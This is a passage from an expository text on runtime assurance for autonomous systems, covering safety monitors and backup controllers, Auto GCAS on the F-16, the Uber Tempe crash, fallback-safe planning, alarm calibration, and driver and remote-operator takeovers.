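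Monitors also check only at intervals. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA include this delay in computer-checked proofs for drones. In one of their examples, two drones fly towards each other along the same line, as they might between tall buildings. The backup moves one of them sideways. If neither flies faster than $V$, they must stay $D$ apart, the sideways acceleration is $a$ and the monitor checks at least every $\tau$ seconds, the primary controller may continue while the distance between them exceeds

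$$D + 2V\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{a}}\right).$$

The square root is the time the drone needs to move $D$ metres sideways. With $V$ = 15 m/s, $D$ = 30 m and $a$ = 3 m/s², the limit is 167 metres if the monitor checks ten times a second and 194 metres if it checks once a second.

The proof needs to know only the primary controller's maximum speed. It has to show that the drone stays safe between checks, that the backup can still recover whenever a check fails, and that the backup then keeps the drone safe.

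### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force has used this design on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the primary controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which can happen if they faint in a tight turn, become disoriented or fixate on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

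The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a buffer. If the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor told him three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

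The system's developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot in a study expected that a single needless pull-up would lead pilots to turn the system off.

To find out which interventions count as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An intervention with less than that remaining doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

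This limits how much uncertainty the system can allow for. An aircraft descending at 50 m/s drops 75 metres in 1.5 seconds. If the map is exact, the 20-metre terrain buffer in the example uses only 0.4 seconds. If position and terrain errors together required a buffer of 100 metres, the system would often intervene before an alert pilot would have acted. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection.

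"Do no harm" also means that Auto GCAS stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed. If it acted on data from a faulty inertial system, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Leaving the pilot in control is reasonable because the pilot can usually fly the aircraft. In a driverless vehicle whose primary controller engineers don't trust, it would be a worse choice to leave that controller in charge.

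The US Air Force Research Laboratory's (AFRL's) *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both figures are undated, and an earlier AFRL article gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. None of these sources counts needless interventions or crashes the system failed to prevent, so AFRL's claim that it can prevent 98% of such crashes is hard to check against the system's record in service. The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

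### The Tempe crash

Uber's experimental automated cars also delayed their interventions to avoid false alarms, but in a much more dangerous way. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report on the crash:

| Time before impact | The software's assessment |
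|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects an object, classified as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 s | "Other", partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, fully in the car's path. Suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 s | Suppression ends. The car begins to slow and warns the safety driver |

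Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it was going, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as stationary. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms were causing needless emergency manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the danger and look for another path, or the safety driver could take over. Afterwards, the car would brake as hard as the software allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would only slow gradually and sound a warning.

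At 43 mph the car covered about 19 metres during the suppression. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 17 mph, though it would not have stopped the car in time. This estimate ignores the short time that brakes need to take effect.

Auto GCAS delays its intervention only while a recovery is still possible. Uber's system always delayed braking by one second, whether or not there was time to wait. If a system waits a second before braking, $\tau$ should include that second. At 43 mph, the car travelled 19 metres during the delay and needed another 26 to brake, so it had to detect the danger at least 45 metres away. It detected the danger at about 22 metres. The classification had been unstable for about four seconds, indicating that the software could not reliably identify what was ahead, and slowing down during that time would have had little downside.

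The Volvo that Uber modified came with emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. A separate backup might therefore have prevented the death even though Uber's perception system failed. The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber stopped disabling Volvo's system.

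### A neural network that steers on the ground

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, tested run-time assurance on an aircraft that steers itself along runways and taxiways. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the design. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Three monitors without learned components estimate the same distance:

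- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger estimated error, and can correct the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate of the other two. It takes over if neither is available.

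The system uses uncertainty estimates to choose which monitor to trust. The inertial monitor is useful only briefly, because its errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration shifts the estimated position by 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

The system chooses between normal speed, slow and halt based on the aircraft's current distance from the centreline and where it would come to rest if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This avoids some unnecessary stops, which matters because a stationary aircraft on a runway is itself a hazard.

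The team used badly trained networks to provoke errors. One was trained only on morning images and steered at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

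He also questions whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. This is fairly easy on a taxiway, because the centreline's position is known and the aircraft can usually stop. Recognising every pedestrian in a city without a learned component would be much harder.

### Backups that nobody has verified

Some backups are also too complex to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, solve this by checking each backup plan while the system is running. At every step:

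1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a complete plan that begins with that command and ends in a safe condition, such as a car parked at the side of the road.
3. A trusted checker simulates the plan, including possible disturbances.
4. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and the vehicle carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the vehicle carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

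Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. They simulated 15 F-16s that started on a circle and crossed to the other side. When neural networks controlled the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With the checker, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

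The checker still needs an accurate model of the vehicle and its surroundings. A stored plan to pull over is safe only if the model includes everything that could be standing at the side of the road.

### Returning control

After an intervention, the system has to decide when to return control to the primary controller. If it does so as soon as the state is recoverable, the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which engineers call chatter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant.

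In the descent example with 20 metres of terrain uncertainty, the backup takes over at 76 metres and the aircraft levels off about 20 metres above the mapped ground, where the state is recoverable again. If the primary controller still commands a descent, the backup immediately takes over again. The uncertainty estimate can also cause this chatter. If the terrain allowance fluctuates between 10 and 30 metres, the switching height jumps between 66 and 86 metres even though the aircraft is moving smoothly.

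The usual remedy for rapid switching between controllers is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. For example, the backup could keep control until the aircraft is climbing and has been above 150 metres for several seconds. Slagel and colleagues' drone returns to its primary controller only after the other drone has passed and is more than $D$ metres behind. Their proof also requires that the condition for using the primary controller holds when that controller takes over, since otherwise the monitor would immediately have to intervene again.

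Hysteresis makes the system switch between controllers less often, but it doesn't correct the primary controller. A neural network that misreads a junction may misread it again 10 seconds later. The Collins system therefore has an additional monitor that checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. The system uses the result to decide whether the aircraft can resume after a slowdown or halt. A neural variant of Simplex also retrains the network after it issues unsafe commands, so that it needs fewer interventions.

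Some backups can't return control to the main controller. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, consider a drone with six rotors whose backup turns off the motors and opens a parachute, so a false alarm ends the flight. They train the switching policy in simulation with a penalty of 1 for leaving the safe region and a smaller penalty $\alpha$ for opening the parachute. If the drone won't get another chance to open it, doing so is worthwhile when the probability of leaving the region exceeds $\alpha$, for example 10% when $\alpha = 0.1$.

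In experiments by Lazarus and colleagues, the learned switch consistently performed better than one designed by hand. They restrict the learned switch to a weighted sum of quantities such as speed and distance to the boundary, because using a neural network in the switch would bring back the problem the architecture is meant to solve.

### A route to approval

Developers of aviation software normally follow the DO-178C standard, under which they must show that the software meets its requirements and contains no unintended functions. Cofer points out that nothing in a neural network's code can be traced to a requirement. Run-time assurance lets developers focus the conventional evidence on the monitor, the switch and the backup. The network may still have unintended functions, but the rest of the system should prevent them from endangering the aircraft.

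The standards body ASTM International published its F3269 standard for this design in 2017, initially for unmanned aircraft. According to Cofer, the goal was for the FAA to accept monitors that meet the standard as sufficient, so that developers could update a complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified. The first version used the Simplex architecture. Hobbs and colleagues say the second also allows filters that modify commands instead of replacing them. NASA has also published guidance.

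Regulators have been more cautious. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning accepts that developers may not be able to explain a learned component sufficiently and that something may have to supervise it. But it treats supervision as a way to reduce the remaining risk, used alongside evidence about the data and training. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance recommends starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. It also distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in operation, which would include a network that retrains itself after each intervention. Neither document lets a monitor replace all evidence about the learned component.

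A monitor can greatly reduce the risk of an accident if it rarely fails at the same time as the network it checks. Suppose a network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent an accident in one in a million of those cases. Accidents then happen once in a billion flight hours, which meets the certification limit. But if 1% of the dangerous commands come from a perception error that also misleads the monitor, accidents happen once in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times the limit. A better backup controller wouldn't change this, because the monitor would not activate it.

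The guarantee holds only if the true state is in $\hat{X}$. If a camera system misses a pedestrian and the monitor uses the same list of objects, $\hat{X}$ contains only states with an empty road, so the monitor lets the car continue because this would be safe on an empty road.

Auto GCAS can help a disoriented pilot because it doesn't depend on what the pilot sees. As AFRL explains, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain map. Those can fail too. For example, a spoofed GPS position would make the system compare the flight path with the wrong terrain. But such errors have little to do with why pilots lose track of the ground. A car has no stored map of pedestrians, so its monitor has to detect them with a different kind of sensor from the one the primary controller uses.

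## Keeping a safe fallback within reach

A backup controller can help only if a safe manoeuvre still exists when it takes over, and that manoeuvre may need the perception that has failed. A car whose cameras stop working can't use them to find the hard shoulder. A delivery drone that can no longer detect obstacles can still descend, but it may come down in a tree or on a road. If it is above the middle of a motorway when detection fails, even an instant and correct alarm leaves it with nowhere safe to land.

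*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* warns that there may not be enough time to plan a safe manoeuvre from the remaining information, even if one still exists when the alarm comes. The vehicle therefore has to keep a fallback manoeuvre ready while its perception still works.

### Recovery sets

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, define a recovery set as a set of states in which a vehicle can stay safe using only the information that survives the failure. Let $x$ be the state and $g(x)$ the measurements that remain accurate, such as speed and tilt. Let $\pi$ be a fixed rule that turns these measurements into a command, and $F$ the function that gives the next state under a disturbance $w$, such as wind. A set $X_R$ of allowed states is a recovery set if

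$$F(x, \pi(g(x)), w) \in X_R \quad \text{for every } x \in X_R \text{ and every possible } w.$$

Once the vehicle is in the set, the rule keeps it there, even though its exact position may be uncertain.

Suppose a drone may land in a field but not on a road. Once it has landed in the field, it can stay safe by doing nothing, even without its camera, so that state is in the recovery set. Sitting on the road is not in the set, because a car could hit the drone. Hovering above the field is also excluded if the drone gets its position from the camera, because without it the wind could slowly carry the drone into a building.

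The recovery set depends on the surroundings. In one simulation by Sinha and colleagues, the drone is in open space and can climb away, so the set contains every state above a certain height. The model leaves out battery limits, though a real drone would eventually run out of power. The field is also safe only if it is empty. The definition accounts for wind but not for a person the blind drone can't see.

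### Planning two paths at once

Fallback-Safe MPC is a predictive controller that always keeps a recovery set within reach. Engineers first choose the largest perception error that the controller has to tolerate, and any larger error counts as a fault. The controller then repeats these steps:

1. It considers every true state that lies within the tolerated error of the current estimate.
2. It plans a normal path towards the goal and a blind path that uses only the surviving measurements. The blind path must be safe from all of those states and under all expected disturbances, and it must end in a recovery set.
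3. It makes both paths start with the same command, and the vehicle carries out that command.
4. If there is no alarm, it starts again. If there is one, the vehicle follows the rest of the last blind path and then stays in the recovery set.

The normal and blind paths share their first command because the next alarm can come only after the vehicle has carried out that command. If the normal path started with a left turn and the blind path with a right turn, the vehicle would already have left the blind path by the time it needed to switch to that path.

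If the vehicle has a valid blind path at one step, it also has one at the next, because it can follow the rest of that path and then stay inside the recovery set for one more step. Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe if it starts with a valid blind path, the surviving measurements remain accurate, and the alarm comes no later than the first fault. Black-box Simplex also stores a checked plan, but Sinha and colleagues' method requires one that the vehicle can carry out without its main perception system.

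Now suppose that a blind landing takes ten seconds and the drone can move sideways at 2 m/s as it descends, which gives it a range of 20 metres. Wind could push it 3 metres off course, and its last position estimate could be wrong by half a metre. It must therefore be within 16.5 metres of the edge of the road to be sure of reaching the field. If we ignore the time it needs to change direction, it can cross a road up to 33 metres wide, because one of the two edges is always within 16.5 metres. Over the middle of a wider road, it couldn't be sure of reaching either edge if its camera failed, however rare such failures are.

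Sinha and colleagues simulated such a crossing. Under Fallback-Safe MPC, the drone first kept the field on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a path it could fly blind to the field on the far side. With a second controller, which looked for a landing path only after the camera had failed, the drone crash-landed on the road. In a simulated landing where vision failed after 1.5 seconds, the aircraft crashed under an ordinary robust controller, but under Fallback-Safe MPC it aborted the landing and climbed away. Fallback-Safe MPC had a perfect alarm in both simulations.

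### Choosing the tolerated error

A larger error tolerance forces the vehicle to keep wider margins in normal operation, while a smaller one makes it trigger the fallback more often. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, Sinha and colleagues set the tolerance at 7 degrees for heading and 1.3 metres for sideways position. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and its fallback was to brake to a stop.

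Suppose the aircraft needs 12.5 metres to stop from 5 m/s and brakes in a straight line. A heading error of 7 degrees moves it 1.5 metres sideways, and the position error brings the total to 2.8 metres. An aircraft that appears to be pointing straight down the runway therefore has a safe exit as long as its estimated position is within 3.2 metres of the centreline. With a tolerance of 15 degrees and 3 metres, the total would be 6.2 metres, and even an aircraft that appeared to be exactly on the centreline would have no guaranteed exit.

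### Calibrating the alarm on first faults

The safety proof assumes a timely alarm, but a learned perception system has no built-in alarm. In the taxiing simulation, the alarm signal is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which has no fixed relation to the actual perception error. Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the reconstruction error threshold that triggers the alarm.

Conformal prediction normally requires cases that are independent or at least interchangeable, and successive images from one run are neither. But the alarm only has to sound by the first fault, so Sinha and colleagues use only the score at the first fault in each faulty calibration run. These scores are independent because they come from independent runs.

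Suppose 20 calibration runs contain a fault, and the threshold is the lowest of the 20 scores. The first fault in a new run goes undetected at that moment only if its score is below all 20. The new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 21 scores, so the probability of this is 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

For $N$ faulty runs and a chosen setting $\delta$, the bound is

$$P(\text{no alarm by the first fault} \mid \text{fault}) \;\leq\; \delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + \text{TV}(P, P').$$

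The second term allows for the limited number of runs. The third allows for changed conditions and is the total variation distance between the distributions of first faults during calibration ($P$) and in operation ($P'$), which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If one first fault in ten comes from something absent during calibration, such as smoke, and the rest are distributed as before, the distance is 0.1 and a bound of 5% becomes 15%.

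Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can tightly bound this distance without further assumptions. It is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller as later operation. The controller matters because it affects the camera's images, so they ran Fallback-Safe MPC during calibration, with a monitor that knew the true perception error and triggered the fallback at the first fault. This also kept the calibration runs safe, but outside a simulator the monitor would need an accurate reference for the vehicle's position.

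The bound limits only missed detections, so it holds even if the score is useless. If healthy and faulty images had the same distribution of scores, a threshold that flagged 95% of faulty images would also flag 95% of healthy ones, and the vehicle would stop almost immediately.

### The taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They then tested it in runs that started in clear weather. In a third of those runs, darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise of varying severity began after 13 to 19 seconds. In a separate demonstration without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

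The alarm was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting. With a permitted risk of 5%, the false alarm rate was close to zero. With a permitted risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback would otherwise have ended in failure.

Up to a fifth of the interventions were therefore unnecessary, even though there were almost no false alarms. This is possible because a trigger counts as a false alarm only if the perception error never exceeds the tolerance during the run, and an aircraft can exceed the tolerance briefly and still stay on the runway.

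The method's main practical advantage is that it needs few calibration runs, because its guarantee depends on the number of faulty runs and not on the network's complexity. Sinha and colleagues describe this as orders of magnitude less data than training required, but they count a whole run as one sample, and each run contains many images. The calibration faults came from the same simulated mix of weather as the test faults, so the test doesn't measure what happens when conditions change again.

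### The distance to aviation targets

To guarantee a risk of at most $\delta$ without triggering all the time, the method needs

$$N > \frac{1}{\delta} - 1$$

faulty calibration runs.

| Permitted share of missed faults | Faulty runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 5% | more than 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 999 |
| 1 in 10 million | more than 9,999,999 |

About 33 of the 100 calibration runs would have had bad weather, and mild bad weather may not cause a fault. That many runs is enough for a risk of 5%, but not 1%.

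These percentages aren't directly comparable with aviation's targets. The 2 in 10 million that EGNOS allows is a risk per approach, and very few approaches have a satellite fault. The certification limit of once in a billion applies to each flight hour. The 5% applies to a simulated taxi run in which a fault has already occurred. A fairer comparison is with RAIM's missed-detection probability, which was 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example. The overall risk with RAIM can be much lower than that because satellite faults are rare.

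If a network had a fault in 1 run in 10,000 and the alarm missed 5% of faults, the risk of an undetected fault would be 1 in 200,000 per run. To reduce that risk to 1 in 10 million, the alarm could miss at most 1 fault in 1,000, and testing this would take about 1,000 faulty runs. At that fault rate, collecting them would take about 10 million runs. A better network would reduce the number of faulty runs needed, but faults would be rarer by the same factor, so the total would still be about 10 million runs.

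Engineers could collect faults faster by provoking them, for example with simulated snow. But provoked faults may differ from those in operation, which would increase the third term of the bound. For a target of 1 in 1,000, even a total variation distance of 1% would be ten times the permitted risk.

### Other ways to continue blind

Contingency planning means planning ahead for events whose form is known but whose timing is not. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes reactive methods, which respond once they have identified the event, from proactive methods, which keep a response ready for each possible outcome. For example, if a neighbouring car might cut in, a proactive planner finds a path whose first part is safe whether or not it does, with a separate continuation for each case. Most research on sensor and actuator failures uses reactive methods,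 but Fallback-Safe MPC applies the proactive approach to perception failures.

*Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (2020), by Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, considers a vehicle that loses sight of another moving object. It models this as a game in which the other object may make the worst possible moves and the vehicle never sees it again. The vehicle must always stay far enough away that some manoeuvre would avoid every path the object could take. According to the review, the vehicle relies only on its inertial sensors during the fallback.

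Suppose a drone flying at its top speed of 5 m/s approaches another drone and can accelerate away at 2 m/s². If the other drone can fly at 3 m/s, the first must keep at least 16 metres away to be able to escape without seeing it. If the other drone were faster than the first, no distance would be enough, because it could eventually reach anywhere the first could fly.

The review also describes a "Blind Safe Stop", which Jonasson and colleagues tested for a car that has lost all external positioning. The stop uses only wheel speed and a sensor in the steering. It has to be short. Braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres, and over that distance a one-degree heading error moves the car 0.9 metres sideways, about the usual gap between a car and the lane marking.

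Both methods depend on detecting the failure. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* assumes instant detection but notes that detection is very challenging in practice. According to the review, many faults are gradual or ambiguous, such as a sensor that slowly loses its calibration. The review also reports that formal guarantees mostly assume bounded perception errors, while work on unfamiliar scenes relies mainly on experiments or probabilistic arguments.

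Some newer methods use large pretrained models to choose or create the fallback. In a 2024 system by Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, a fast test detects an unusual scene and a slower language model selects a response. The planner keeps several fallback paths open until the language model finishes. If that takes two seconds, a vehicle moving at 5 m/s needs paths that remain usable for another 10 metres. FORTRESS (2025), by Ganai and colleagues, generates new fallback plans for hazards such as road closures instead of choosing from a fixed list.

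### What to do while confidence is low

A vehicle may not need to abandon its task when confidence in its estimates is briefly low, but it still needs a command. *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems* (Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) studies a drone that estimates its heading relative to a ground vehicle from camera images. A monitor accepts an estimate if the ground vehicle appears large enough in the image and recent estimates vary little. Otherwise, the drone can repeat its last command or adjust that command part of the way towards the new estimate.

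They added random noise to the vehicle's position or size in the image and measured the average heading error of the resulting commands:

| Policy | No added noise | Strongest position noise | Strongest size noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out every estimate | 0.09° | 0.75° | 0.23° |
| Repeat the last command | 0.10° | 3.22° | 0.35° |
| Move part of the way | 0.10° | 0.50° | 0.25° |

Under the strongest position noise, the monitor accepted only 1.6% of the estimates. Those were more accurate than average, with an error of 0.44 degrees, but the commands the drone repeated between them were badly out of date. Moving part of the way solved this problem. But in the other two columns, the monitor made the drone slightly less accurate than carrying out every estimate.

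Partial updates work well here because the added noise is random and tends to average out, but a consistent error doesn't average out. If every estimate is wrong by 10 degrees in the same direction and each step moves the command a fifth of the way toward the estimate, the command is off by 8.9 degrees after ten steps. Ahmari and colleagues used recorded indoor data, so their commands never affected what the camera recorded next. The method also doesn't guarantee that a safe exit remains.

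### The cost of an exit

Keeping a safe fallback within reach affects every trip, including the vast majority in which nothing fails. The drone has to slow down before it reaches a road and avoid wide roads altogether. According to the review, binary, eyes-closed fallbacks tend to be too conservative for motorway speeds.

Keeping a safe fallback within reach also takes computing time. Fallback-Safe MPC needs only one blind path per recovery set because it assumes that only one thing can fail. In the road simulation, it solved the planning problem once for each field and chose the solution with the lower objective value. If the speed sensor could fail as well as the camera, the drone would need more blind paths, for losing the speed sensor alone and for losing both. In planners that consider sequences of events, three possibilities at each of five steps give 243 branches. Such planners usually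 stop branching after a few steps or discard unlikely branches, which risks discarding an important one.

Fallback-Safe MPC also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm. If the rain stops a minute later, the aircraft stays where it braked. Sinha and colleagues leave recovery to future work because their statistical guarantee covers only the first fault of a run. A vehicle that could resume might face several faults on one trip. If it faced ten, and the alarm had an independent 5% chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one would be about 40%. Resuming would also require calibration with examples of later faults and a reliable way to tell when the perception error is back within the tolerance.

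## Handing the decision to a person

When a vehicle can't resolve its uncertainty, it can hand the decision to a person, who may see at once, for example, that a dark shape is a shadow. How well this works depends on how much the person has to find out first, how long they have to decide, and what the vehicle does in the meantime.

| Arrangement | What the person must know | Time available | What the vehicle does while waiting |
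|---|---|---|---|
| A driver or pilot on board takes over | The whole situation, and how the vehicle responds to the controls | Usually a few seconds | A car keeps driving and may slow down. An autopilot may simply disconnect |
| A remote assistant answers a question | Enough to answer that question | As long as the vehicle can safely wait | Stays in control, often at a standstill |
| A remote driver steers | Everything around the vehicle, seen through its cameras | Fractions of a second once the vehicle moves | Stands still until the driver connects |

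### Takeover times

Most takeover research concerns cars that let the driver read or watch a video until the car asks for help. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The time budget runs from the request until the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. With a budget of seven seconds, a driver who takes over in three has four seconds left to brake or change lanes.

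Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 (in an experiment with a 60-second countdown). Comparisons within experiments show what makes a difference:

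| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver holds a device | 1.33 s longer |
| Driver's eyes are closed before the request | 1.19 s longer |
| Larger time budget | 1.35 s longer |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s shorter |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers take longer when they have more time to respond, which suggests that measured times don't always show how fast a driver could react.

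Liang and colleagues warn against basing the time budget on the average, because some drivers take far longer. In one experiment they list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to react, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed data, about 8% of these drivers would not have reacted within seven seconds, a budget that many experiments use. The test situation wasn't urgent, so the share might be smaller in an emergency. The studies in the review recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. If the budget is very long, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm.

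To give a driver seven seconds' warning at 120 km/h, a car must detect the need for a takeover 233 metres ahead. Its uncertainty estimate may not rise until much later. In tests with real vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane.

### What happens after the driver reacts

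A driver can react in time and still crash. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues tested 118 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself at 110 km/h while they read a text for about six minutes. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car eight seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and three seconds later the first was in the driver's blind spot. The driver could move between the two, let both pass, or brake to a stop. Schnebelen and colleagues adapted this scenario from an earlier experiment in which 59% of drivers hit another vehicle.

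In 71% of cases, the best model correctly predicted whether a driver would avoid a collision. Drivers did better if they had good spatial working memory and hand-eye coordination and drove a lot. Those who scored higher on tests of inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an unwanted response, crashed more often, possibly because they concentrated harder on the text. A car normally has none of this information about its driver, so its time budget has to be long enough for less capable drivers.

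Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads in cars with assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 66% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, so these were mostly not responses to a request to take over.

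In 2,031 cases the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the handover. The gap was already shrinking and might have shrunk further under the assistance system, so these results don't prove that the drivers made things worse. But they are a good reason to keep collision monitoring active after the driver takes control.

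### Why rare requests are harder

Experiments probably make drivers look better prepared than they would be in ordinary use. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant went through nine takeovers, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year in a car that needs help every 30,000 kilometres gets one request every two years. By then they may have forgotten what to do, and they have had little reason to watch the road. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, one recent takeover made the next a second faster, but much of that benefit has presumably gone after two years. Professional pilots can be unprepared too, as the crew of Air France 447 were when their autopilot disconnected.

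Making requests rarer can still improve safety overall. Suppose better automation cuts requests to a tenth, but drivers become twice as likely to fail at each one. Total failures drop by 80%. However, a manufacturer that took its failure rate from an experiment with frequent requests would expect a 90% drop, and would underestimate the remaining risk by half.

### Remote driving

A remote driver has the same task as a driver on board but sees the road through cameras, with a delay. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and nearly all replied that the staff can't drive the vehicles. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that its specialists can only give information or advice.

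Tesla's reply describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a vehicle out of a bad position. The operator starts from a standstill, after checks of the connection and the vehicle, and can drive at no more than 10 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Driving slowly reduces the effect of the delay, because in 300 milliseconds a car travels 5.4 metres at 40 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph.

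Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, the company had used the tool only in training.

### Questions to a remote assistant

A remote assistant doesn't have to react to traffic. Waymo's cars send the assistant a question when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when the software could confidently proceed. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits, and it can reject the answer. In the vast majority of cases, it resolves the question before anyone replies. If it can't keep a stable connection, it looks for a safe place to pull over. Aurora's trucks also carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody responds.

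Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay for data was about 150 milliseconds for centres in the US and 250 for those abroad. The car also has to wait for an assistant to become free, look at the scene and reply, which according to Waymo's letter brings the average to "a matter of seconds".

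### The San Francisco power cut

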